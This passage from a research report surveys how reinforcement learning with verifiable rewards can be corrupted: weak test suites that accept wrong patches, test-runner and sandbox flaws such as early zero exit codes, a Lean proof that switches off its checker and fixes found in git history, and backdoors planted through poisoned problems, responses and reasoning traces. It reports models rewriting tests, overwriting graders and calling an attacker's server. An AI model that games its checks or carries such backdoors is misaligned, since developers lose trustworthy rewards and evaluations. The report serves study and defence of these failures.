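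A wrong patch can pass without anyone cheating. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another Django task, in which the program passes a database password to PostgreSQL through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches from coding agents left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

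### How many tasks accept a wrong patch?

For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan gave an attacking model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and the model proposed up to three patches. For most of the patches that passed the tests, a second model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. If a patch gave a different result from the gold patch on any input, Rajan counted the task as hackable.

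| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on a case the bug report states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the test suite. The last row is probably closest to the conditions a policy faces in training, where it doesn't normally see the gold patch.

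Running the code showed that the patches behaved differently, but a patch can differ without being wrong if it handles an unusual input in another acceptable way. Rajan also read the patches from the Sonnet 4 attack and judged that the tests for 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%, had accepted a real hack. Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed, and a model decided which inputs the bug report covered. All 49 tasks came from two projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

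The comparison with the gold patch was essential. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched it except for trivial differences such as spacing. For a small bug, the shortest way to pass the tests may be to fix it. The first version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6%, but three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable had accepted only the correct fix.

### Wrong patches in training data

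Rajan also examined the training records of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent that learned only from patches that had passed their tests. Rajan set aside the patches that matched the gold patch and ran 873 of the others to compare their behavior with the gold patch's. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the bug report describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) wrong. It judged most of the other differences harmless, such as a different ordering. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more patches as wrong. Both models therefore judged 6.4% of the patches wrong, and at least one model judged 10.5% wrong. No person labelled any of these patches.

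Using the same method, a model also judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) in R2E-Gym's training records to be wrong. The rate was 2.3% when the method was applied to NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection. The three figures aren't directly comparable, because the projects and review procedures differed.

Some of the wrong patches would matter a lot in real software. One removed a login service's checks that requests arrived over an encrypted connection. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, even though the user had chosen the setting meant to prevent this. The tests didn't check either security feature.

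These rates are far below the 57.8% in the attack experiment, partly because the attacker was trying to cheat, while the agents that produced the training records were trying to solve the tasks. The records show only what the tests accepted from one kind of model, and the attack shows that they would accept more. Reinforcement learning could push a policy towards behaving like the attacker if it tries cheating during training and is rewarded for it.

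### Do weak tests make a worse model?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a direct test of this on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Its main predictions and analyses were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before the results existed. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was trained on the same 250 exercises with two rewards. One used MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Training was run five times with each reward, for 400 steps each time.

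The model trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward. It did only 0.20 points worse on exercises neither model had trained on, when these were scored with the larger test sets. The uncertainty range ran from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, so the experiment rules out a large loss at this scale but not a small one.

Much of the extra reward went to bad code. The weak tests accepted 2,821 programs that the larger sets rejected, and a detailed audit found that about 48% of these were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of time limits or faults in the larger test sets. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the larger set, so training reinforced only those programs.

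The model still didn't learn to produce more of them. Their share of the rewarded programs was about the same at the end of training as at the beginning. Two other model families also showed no increase over 800 steps, although the experiment with one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have left existing errors uncorrected without teaching new ones.

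In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found clearer harm from weak tests on larger software tasks. They collected 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the gold patch, which is the usual standard for publishing a task. A language-model agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them. On 5,351 of the tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

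The researchers strengthened most of these test suites and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, using either the original or the strengthened tests and keeping everything else the same. With the strengthened tests, the model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps. With the original tests, its best score in 350 steps was 55.5%.

During training, the weaker model looked like the better one. The software retired any task whose tests the model passed in all eight attempts. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the strengthened ones. The model trained on the original tests had presumably never solved some of its retired tasks, and it lost the chance to practise them. Weak tests can therefore limit what a model learns even if it never learns to cheat.

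The two results may differ because a larger share of the *Arctic-SWE* training tasks had faulty tests. In the MBPP experiment, a check before training found leaks in 77 of the 250 exercises. For *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks whose tests had already accepted a wrong patch. Their model was also larger, and its tasks took many steps instead of one short answer. But most of their comparisons used a single run per condition, so some of the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. The MBPP result is more reliable, although the *Arctic-SWE* experiment is closer to how developers now train coding agents.

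### Why a deliberate gap could do more harm

An accidental gap in a test suite usually affects only one task, and the wrong programs that pass because of it have little in common. On the MBPP exercise with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. A policy that found one would have learned nothing useful for the next exercise.

An attacker could put the same gap in every test suite, and the multiplication experiment in the previous section suggests that a shared error is much more persistent than separate ones. The attacker could also choose a gap that matches a pattern the policy already produces, which an accidental gap would do only by luck. Egashira and colleagues showed in arithmetic experiments why that choice matters, but they list code generation among the areas where their findings still need testing.

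The security examples suggest that someone could mount such an attack by deleting every test for an encrypted connection from a collection of web-programming tasks. Each altered suite would look like the many real ones that never had such a test. A policy might gradually stop writing the connection check, since code without it is shorter and would earn the same reward. But equal rewards would not directly favor the insecure code under GRPO, so the policy might just keep whatever habit it started with. None of these experiments tried this attack.

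A gap that the policy can exploit in every task is more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded its code. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini tried to cheat and failed, then went back to ordinary solutions for a while before it succeeded. It eventually overwrote the grader in 99.9% of its attempts, and it could then solve only 1.2% of the programming problems. Even a gap that is open in every task may go unused, however. In a second experiment of this kind, only two of eight models learned to cheat without being shown how.

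### The test runner and the sandbox

A test runner turns a test suite's results into a reward. It starts a sandbox, adds the model's patch to the project, runs the tests and reads their output. If any step goes wrong, even a good test suite can give the wrong reward. One runner may also serve thousands of tasks, so a fault in it can affect many of them, which makes it more like a fault in an answer checker than a missing test.

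| Step | How an altered runner could change the reward |
|---|---|
| Start the sandbox | Leave the gold patch where the model can find it |
| Apply the model's patch | Leave out part of the patch and test the remainder |
| Choose the tests | Skip a test that the patch would fail |
| Run them | Shorten the time limit, so that slow but correct programs fail |
| Read the output | Count an unfinished run as a pass |

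The last row needs only a small change. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero normally means success. A program that exits with zero before the tests have checked anything can look as if it passed, so a careful runner also counts the tests that finished. If an attacker deleted that count, exiting early with zero would earn the reward on every task. Ordinary Python programs sometimes call the exit function, so a policy might well discover this by accident.

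*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an exit code is meaningful only if it reflects the intended checks. It recommends keeping each test's name and result, so that a skipped test isn't mistaken for one that passed. It also describes an older study of automatic repairs to PHP, a programming language, in which the test setup used the repaired PHP program to help judge its own tests, so a faulty repair could affect its own verdict.

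Something similar can happen even with a proof checker. Rajan attacked several tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, including one that asked for a proof in Lean. The attacking model submitted a proof containing a custom command that switched off Lean's central check, and the grader accepted it. Lean is therefore a reliable checker only if the submission can't change how it runs.

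Sandboxes can also contain the answers. A software project normally comes with a record of its past changes, and in many SWE-bench containers that record includes the later commit with the official fix. Liu and colleagues ran a Qwen model on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, with this history and the internet both available. The model cheated on 19 of them, mostly by finding the fix in the history. It solved 65% of the tasks with this access and 50% after the researchers removed the history and blocked the network, which ended the cheating. These were evaluation runs, but a model in training could use the same shortcut and be rewarded for it. An attacker who controlled a shared sandbox image could put the history back, and the image would look like the ordinary default.

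A test-running script in Rajan's own software was supposed to stop if a patch didn't fit the project. Instead, it applied the parts that fitted, discarded the rest and ran the tests without reporting an error. The resulting verdicts were for partial patches that nobody had written. In a training run, rewards based on such verdicts would look like any others in the log.

### Tests that reject correct programs

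A developer usually writes a test for a bug after fixing it, so the test can depend on details of that fix. For example, it might require the exact wording of an error message that the bug report doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues found 1,233 tasks, about 7% of their collection, whose tests required something that the bug report didn't state. They kept these tasks but rewrote the reports to include the missing requirement.

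The problem seems to be more common among hard tasks. According to Rajan, OpenAI examined 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the tests in at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. These tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

If a test requires an error message that the task doesn't state, and no response in the group guesses it, the policy learns nothing from the task. If one response happens to use the right words, GRPO strongly reinforces that choice and discourages other responses that may be equally correct.

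An attacker could stop a model from learning a subject by adding one impossible test to every task on that subject, which would make all the rewards zero. Egashira and colleagues note that training can't improve a model on a topic if the checker rejects everything it writes there. Developers might pay little attention to these tasks, because some training software automatically drops tasks that the model repeatedly fails, and the altered tasks would look like they were too hard.

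### Why test suites are hard to repair

Developers increasingly ask language models to write extra tests for weak test suites. Rajan tried this on the hackable SWE-bench tasks. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had simple bugs, such as importing a module from the wrong place. One expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Adding these tests to a training environment would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

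Using another model to check the new tests didn't solve the problem. In one run, the judging model marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests on both the gold patch and the exploits, only one repair worked. Repairs worked much more often when each new test had to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong one. A larger search of SWE-agent-LM-32B's training records had found 324 wrong patches, and this method produced a working test for 290 of them.

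A test can meet both conditions and still be too narrow. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their software looked for tests that depended on details of the gold patch, rewrote them, and confirmed that the gold patch still passed. The researchers then checked the results by hand and revised the added tests for 53 tasks, which still depended on such details. The final suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

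*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* suggests that developers wouldn't have to repair every exercise's tests. In the main MBPP experiment, 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger test sets. For some of these exercises, however, the larger set was the one that needed fixing.

The difficulty of repairing test suites also gives an attacker an opportunity. Maintainers have good reason to accept stronger tests, and honest contributors already submit many faulty ones. Maintainers can catch a test that rejects the official fix (the "gold patch") by running the test on it, but this check misses a test that rejects every other correct approach. A reviewer who found such a test would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

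## Can poisoned problems plant hidden behaviour while the answers stay correct?

Wrong reference answers, faulty checkers and weak tests all cause harm by making the reward wrong. An attacker can also cause harm while every reward stays correct, because the checker checks only the final answer, which is a small part of the response.

### One score for a whole response

Suppose one of the six correct responses to the rectangle problem also recommends a brand of ruler. The checker finds the 12 and ignores the rest, so this response gets the same advantage as the other correct ones, +0.58. GRPO applies that figure to every token in the response, including the recommendation. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attribute the attacks they studied to this use of a single number for a whole response.

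Training usually doesn't reinforce stray content. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong responses is, on average, neither reinforced nor discouraged. An attacker therefore has to make the unwanted behaviour more common in correct responses than in wrong ones.

### Problems that reward compliance

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attacker can add problems to a training set but can't alter the checker. Each poisoned item combines a harmful request with an ordinary problem that has a correct reference answer. The instructions around them act as the trigger and lead the model to either address both parts or answer neither. A refusal therefore contains no final answer and gets no reward, while a response that complies with the harmful request and also solves the problem gets the full reward.

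Safety training makes harmful responses rare, but a model that writes many responses will still occasionally comply. If one response in a group of eight complies and solves the problem, its advantage is +2.65, while each of the seven refusals gets −0.38. Over many training steps, this teaches the model to comply whenever the trigger appears. The checker's verdicts are all correct, so an audit of them or of the reference answers would find nothing wrong.

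The researchers added 200 poisoned items to each of three training sets: about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks. They used GRPO to train five models on each mixture, then sent the models harmful requests with the trigger attached. The table gives the maths results.

| Model | Harmful before training | Harmful after clean training | Harmful after poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
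|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Science and programming gave similar results, and the rate after poisoned training was between 60.5% and 76.3% in every case. Across all 15 combinations of model and subject, the rate rose by an average of about 55 percentage points over the original model. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 73%, which doesn't match its table.) Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved much like the others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.2 on tests of ordinary safety after poisoned maths training and 33.5 after clean training.

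Two hundred poisoned items is very few for a change this large, since a few hundred wrong reference answers would barely lower a model's accuracy. The researchers chose the items using Llama 3 models, and the items then worked on Qwen and Mistral. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a backdoor through a public dataset without knowing who will train on it.

The researchers sampled eight responses to each triggered request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The resulting percentages are a reasonable measure of the danger from someone who can keep trying, but they overstate how often a single response is harmful. The safety scores without the trigger are instead averages over the responses.

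Some of the effect also comes from the trigger text rather than the training. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 forbidden requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 2% of plain requests and 18% of those with the trigger. After poisoned training, the figure with the trigger was 59%. A different automated judge put these three figures at 13%, 10% and 49%. The two sets of scores differ on whether the trigger alone increases harmful responses from the original model, but in both, training explains most of the rise.

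The same researchers also planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Fifty examples had about as much effect as 200 did under RLVR, but on harmful tasks unlike those in training, the fine-tuned backdoor worked 38.9% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the RLVR one. Two defences designed for backdoors cut the fine-tuned version's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5% but left the RLVR version's at 57.0% and 61.0%. The models in this comparison trained only on poisoned data, which isn't how a developer would encounter it.

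Longer reasoning didn't reduce harmful responses either. After poisoned maths training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded harmfully to 84.2% of triggered requests, up from 22.5%. The rate was slightly higher when the model reasoned for longer.

The attack's main weakness is that the poisoned items are conspicuous. The triggers are long instructions, which according to the paper are easier to detect than the single words used in many other backdoors. A harmful request attached to a maths problem would also look out of place to anyone who read it, although many people train on public datasets without reading every entry.

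### Correct answers with unwanted working

In decentralised training, several participants generate responses on their own computers and send them to one another. Each participant then scores all the responses and updates its own copy of the model. Blagoev and colleagues cite INTELLECT-2, an earlier Prime Intellect model, as an example. A malicious participant can write a response by hand that gives the correct answer, and put anything in the working.

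The researchers tested this with four participants, one of them malicious, who trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. They ran each attack five times, for 100 steps each time, and measured what the honest participants' models had learned. They also tried two defences. One checked whether each token was among the 50 to which the model itself assigned the highest probability at that point. The other used a second, 14-billion-parameter model to check each response and cancel the reward if anything in it looked wrong or irrelevant.

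| Planted content | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the working | In nearly 100% of responses within 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Failed until about step 50, after which the models unlearned the claim |
| An import of the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
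| Needlessly long working | Responses more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

For the false equation, the attacker's working stated that 2 × 2 is 5 but then continued as if it were 4, so the final answer was still correct. The honest models used the 5 in later steps. In one response, a model added 2 and 2 to get 5 rides, multiplied by 6 tickets each, and got the wrong total. The honest models also did worse on new questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The attack therefore damaged the models' arithmetic even though every response that taught them the false equation had passed the checker.

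The researchers also worked out how many responses the attacker needs. Suppose that a share *p* of a group comes from the attacker and earns the reward, and that all the other responses fail. Multiplying the advantage of each malicious response by their share of the group gives their combined effect:

$$p \cdot \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The effect is greatest, at 0.5, when half of the responses are malicious, but is still 0.4 when only a fifth are. It shrinks as honest responses start to earn the reward too, because the malicious ones then stand out less. Consistent with this, most of the attacks took longer to work on a more capable model with three billion parameters.

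The false equation got past the token check because "5" is among a model's 50 most probable next tokens after "2 + 2 =". The check also requires all participants to have the same model. Overlong working got past both defences because nothing in it was wrong, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting its length instead.

The second model rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions, and when it gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 86% of the responses with the planted phrase. However, Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that checkers which reason first were often easier to fool about final answers, so the best design may depend on what the checker has to catch. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the responses with the phrase. When the models being trained also judged the responses, they ended up accepting everything because the reward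 did not penalise bad verdicts.

These attacks need much more access than poisoning a dataset does. Someone who contributes a problem to DAPO supplies only a question and an answer. In ordinary centralised training, the policy writes every response, so no outsider can insert one. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO reinforces unwanted content in a correct response, but someone who controls only the problems must first get the policy to produce that content, as the instructions in *Backdoors in RLVR* do.

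### When clean training strengthens an old backdoor

Training on clean problems with correct answers and a sound checker can still strengthen a backdoor that is already in the model. Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026).

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on ordinary examples mixed with some poisoned ones, in which the assistant sends the user's question to a server run by the attacker and uses the reply. Afterwards the models did this in at most 0.2% of their responses, which a routine test would probably miss. The researchers then ran GRPO on clean data. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so on a hard question a response that contacted it would often earn the reward while the other responses in its group failed. GRPO then reinforced that response,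 including the call to the server.

Qwen made no recorded calls to the server for the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it was calling the server on nearly every training question. Haiku's call rate reached about 98%, and between 40% and 65% in three repeat runs. Both models called the server less often on new kinds of question, at about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

In another version, the poisoned examples contacted the server only when the question included a standard instruction for multiple-choice tests. Planting this behaviour took 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and 9 for Haiku. After clean training, Qwen called the server on about 30% of new questions with the instruction and on none without it. Haiku called it on about 73% with the instruction and 7% without.

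The attacker's server found its answers by looking up each question in public copies of GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the other datasets used in training. It could pass any question it didn't find to a stronger model, but in these experiments it found every one. The attacker could also use the public datasets to see which phrases were likely to recur during reinforcement learning, and so choose a trigger without seeing the developer's own data. A shared set of reference answers can therefore help an attacker who hasn't altered it.

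Such a run would look like a success to the developer. In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, but most of that gain came from the server, as the share of responses that called it rose from 2% to 97%.

The researchers also had the server attach extra material to its correct answers, such as an example of code with a security flaw. The model copied this into its response, and the reward for the correct answer reinforced the copied code as well. By the end of training, Qwen wrote code with the same flaw in 72% of its responses to new programming requests, up from 6%, even when it didn't contact the server. A model with no poisoned examples stayed at 2%. The effect was much smaller in NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano, which ended at 18% to 22%. A similar attempt to make Haiku promote a brand of 3D printer failed because Haiku recognised the advertisement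 and refused to copy it, although it still sent questions to the server.

For this attack to work, the attacker has to poison an earlier stage of training and keep a server running, and the developer has to let the model reach the internet during reinforcement learning. The initial habit also has to be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues began with a more weakly poisoned Qwen model, 600 steps of training didn't amplify the backdoor. Someone who checked which outside addresses the model had contacted would probably notice the calls to the attacker's server, but general-purpose tools were bad at detecting them. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged none of them, and only one of the 22 responses flagged by a language-model auditor was a call to the server.

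Other backdoors respond differently to later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in the web text used to pretrain a four-billion-parameter model. It was meant to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker when a request mentioned certain file paths. The model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after clean GRPO. Running the command presumably didn't help the model earn rewards, so GRPO wouldn't have reinforced the behaviour, but it didn't remove it either.

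In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. They then trained the models on clean data showing human preferences for harmless responses, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero with both training methods they tried. The backdoor returned when they poisoned the preference data too, even with amounts of poison that had little effect alone.

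The three results are consistent if the outcome depends on how the planted behaviour affects the reward. Calling the server raised the reward, running the attacker's command probably made no difference, and complying with harmful requests lowered it. Sanderson and colleagues also describe centralised GRPO as robust to poisoned preference data, but that doesn't show it is robust to poisoned problems, which reach the model by a different route.

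### HarmRLVR and poisoned reasoning traces

Two other results involve different kinds of access, so they are not direct evidence about poisoned problem sets. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and only 64 harmful requests to remove the safety training from five models with seven or eight billion parameters. On average, 96.01% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 8.87% before training. But the attacker runs the training and chooses the reward, which comes from a language model that scores how harmful each response is. The resulting model complies without any trigger, so a simple safety test would expose it. The study is more relevant to people who download an open model to misuse it than to developers who download a corrupted dataset.

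A reasoning trace is a worked solution, often written by a stronger model. Poisoned traces are closer to the problem of shared data, because developers publish large collections of traces for supervised fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the working in such traces but kept the questions and the correct final answers. They used s1K, a public set of 1,000 traces, and changed 10 chemistry solutions to mention a fictional textbook. After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recommended the book in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials, and never in answers on other subjects.

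The altered traces didn't have to concern the attacker's target subject. Chemistry solutions that mentioned a commercial privacy service led the model to recommend it in 69% of answers about online privacy. Teaching the model false information was harder, and traces with a false account of a chemical concept succeeded 43% of the time. In programming, altering 200 of 20,000 traces made the model import the wrong code library in 98% of the tested web-scraping tasks.

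A developer would have had good reason to keep the altered data. The model trained to recommend the privacy service scored 88.2% on MATH-500, up from 78.0% before fine-tuning. An automated reviewer set to discard 2% of clean traces caught only 4% of the poisoned ones.

Here the model learns by imitating the trace, so no checker or advantage is involved. Checking the final answers wouldn't remove the poisoned traces, because those answers are correct. SWE-smith's agent records, which researchers selected by test results, have the same weakness. A developer who trains on traces like these before RLVR could carry a planted habit into the RLVR stage, where its effect on the reward would partly determine whether it grew.

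### What have the experiments left untested?

The studies differ too much for anyone to rank the attacks by their success rates.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Models | Amount of poisoned material | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoors in RLVR* | Some of the problems | 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 200 problems, about 2% | Any of eight responses is harmful |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Some of the responses during training | 1.5 and 3 billion | One participant in four | A response contains the planted content |
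| Lai and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples and a server | 8 billion, and Claude Haiku 4.5 | As few as 9 examples | A response calls the server |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Reasoning traces | 1.5 to 14 billion | 1% of traces | A response contains the planted content |
| *HarmRLVR* | The whole training run | 7 to 8 billion | All the training data | A response gets the top harmfulness rating |

Of these studies, only the first tests an attacker limited to adding problems to an RLVR dataset. Its largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models, and the effect of size is unclear. Within the Qwen family, the maths backdoor's success rate fell from 74.4% to 64.3% as the models grew. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, and Chaudhari and colleagues also found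 larger models easier to poison. The attacks work in different ways, so neither trend reliably predicts how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would respond.

Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that a further round of safety training after RLVR might also suppress the backdoor, but *Backdoors in RLVR* reports no test of this. Many developers run more than one stage of training, so a backdoor that is strong at the end of RLVR may be weaker by the time the model reaches users.

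The biggest gap in the evidence concerns poisoned problems that look ordinary. These studies planted only one hidden behaviour through problems alone, compliance with harmful requests, and it took long instructions that a careful reader would notice. A problem set that taught a model to import an unsafe library without such instructions would be much harder to spot. To build one, an attacker would have to write natural-looking problems on which responses that use the library earn more reward than responses that don't, and none of these experiments tried that.

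## How far would one corrupted component spread?

A corrupted checker or answer set can affect other people's models in four ways. Developers can train with it directly, train on a larger dataset that includes it, or train on another model's responses that someone kept because the faulty checker accepted them. They can also use the faulty checker to evaluate a finished model, which doesn't change the model but can hide what training did to it.

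Nobody appears to have published a study that follows one corrupted checker or dataset through models that several teams trained independently. Any estimate of spread is therefore an inference from records of reuse and from experiments that mostly involve one model at a time.

### Direct reuse

Every team that installs an altered checker gets the same faulty rule, but the rule may affect models differently. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any response containing "python", the rule ruined both of their main models but left an instruction-trained Qwen almost unharmed.

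*Backdoors in RLVR* comes closest to testing spread. Its 200 poisoned items worked on five models from three families, but one team trained all five with the same software and settings. Other teams would use different prompts and filters, and some of those filters might remove the poisoned items before training.

### Datasets compiled from the altered one

An altered entry can also reach people who have never used the original dataset. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to trace the sources of 83 popular datasets, then the sources of those sources. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. The chains were longest in mathematics, where 19 datasets drew directly on MATH and 13 on NuminaMath. The true number of links is probably higher, because the agents could find only documented sources.

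Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, shows how far individual entries can spread. Its problems are meant for testing models, so they are easy to recognise in training data. Li and colleagues found 79.48% of the benchmark in DeepScaleR and 57.97% in Big-Math, which both took problems directly from it. A later collection, Caco-1.3M, never used Omni-MATH itself but inherited 37.95% of it through these two. Fewer than half of the Omni-MATH problems in DeepScaleR and Big-Math therefore reached Caco-1.3M. Altered entries might be lost at a similar rate, unless the filters used to build a later collection happened to favour them.

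Dataset compilers often keep a question through several rounds of reuse and have a new model write the response. If they also recompute the reference answer, an altered one is replaced. A poisoned question, like those in *Backdoors in RLVR*, is more likely to survive.

### How much does dilution help?

Suppose an attacker alters 170 answers in a set of 17,000 problems, or 1% of the set. If someone then merges the whole set into a mixture of 100,000 problems, the altered answers make up 0.17% of the mixture. The table shows how many problems an altered checker would score in the same two datasets.

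| What the attacker altered | Problems affected in the original set | Problems affected in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 170 reference answers | 170 (1%) | 170 (0.17%) |
| A checker used only for the original set | 17,000 (100%) | 17,000 (17%) |
| A checker used for every problem | 17,000 (100%) | 100,000 (100%) |

The case in the middle row can occur because verl, for example, chooses a checker by dataset name. An altered checker misjudges only the responses that its faulty rule covers. But adding more problems to the dataset doesn't dilute the rule's effect if the same checker scores them too.

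Altering 0.17% of the answers is probably far too little to noticeably reduce a model's general accuracy. Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points when 10% of its references were wrong. If that loss shrank in proportion, it would be 0.15 points at 1% and about 0.03 points at 0.17%. One problem in MATH-500 is worth 0.2 points, so neither loss would be visible on that test.

Trigger attacks seem to depend more on the number of poisoned items than on their share. The 200 items in *Backdoors in RLVR* made up roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the training sets. The backdoor worked about equally well when the researchers varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned items fixed, probably because clean problems don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. The attack might still work in a mixture of 100,000 problems, where 200 items would be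 only 0.2%, but the main experiments used much smaller sets.

A short training run could offer some protection. With 64 problems per step, 500 steps would cover 32,000 of the 100,000 problems, including about 64 of the 200 poisoned items.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a hidden trigger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 5,000 of them. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, Qwen answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Their explanation is that the ordinary lists let the model connect the behaviour with the name instead of the task.

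The effect still needed enough poisoned examples. In a similar experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a Gemma model on outdated bird names, which can make a model write as if it were living in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model did this in 77.3% of responses to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in 7.7%. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so RLVR might behave differently. But the clean data that strengthened the trigger most was very similar to the poisoned data, and merging several sets of maths problems adds data of this kind.

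### Responses that a faulty check accepted

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate responses from a stronger one, keeping only those that pass a check. *OpenDataArena* (2025) lists this kind of selection among the usual ways of making new open datasets. If the check is faulty, the wrong responses it accepts become training examples for the next model.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a number puzzle in which the model must combine several given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two short Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The reward depended mostly on whether the returned test passed, and slightly on correct formatting. The researchers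 also checked each solution against the original puzzle, but didn't use the result in training.

The researchers collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks that nobody had planted. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the test. The researchers trained six smaller models to imitate the responses they had kept, then trained them further with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles.

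The researchers chose these six models because none of them learned to hack from GRPO alone. They excluded two other models that did from this comparison.

| Model | GRPO alone | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Didn't learn to hack | Hacked in 80–90% of responses at its peak |
| Qwen3-8B | Didn't learn to hack | Hacked in 80–90% of responses at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | Didn't learn to hack | Under 20% |
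| Llama-3.2-3B | Didn't learn to hack | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Didn't learn to hack | Little or none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Didn't learn to hack | Near zero throughout |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Learned to hack | Not included |
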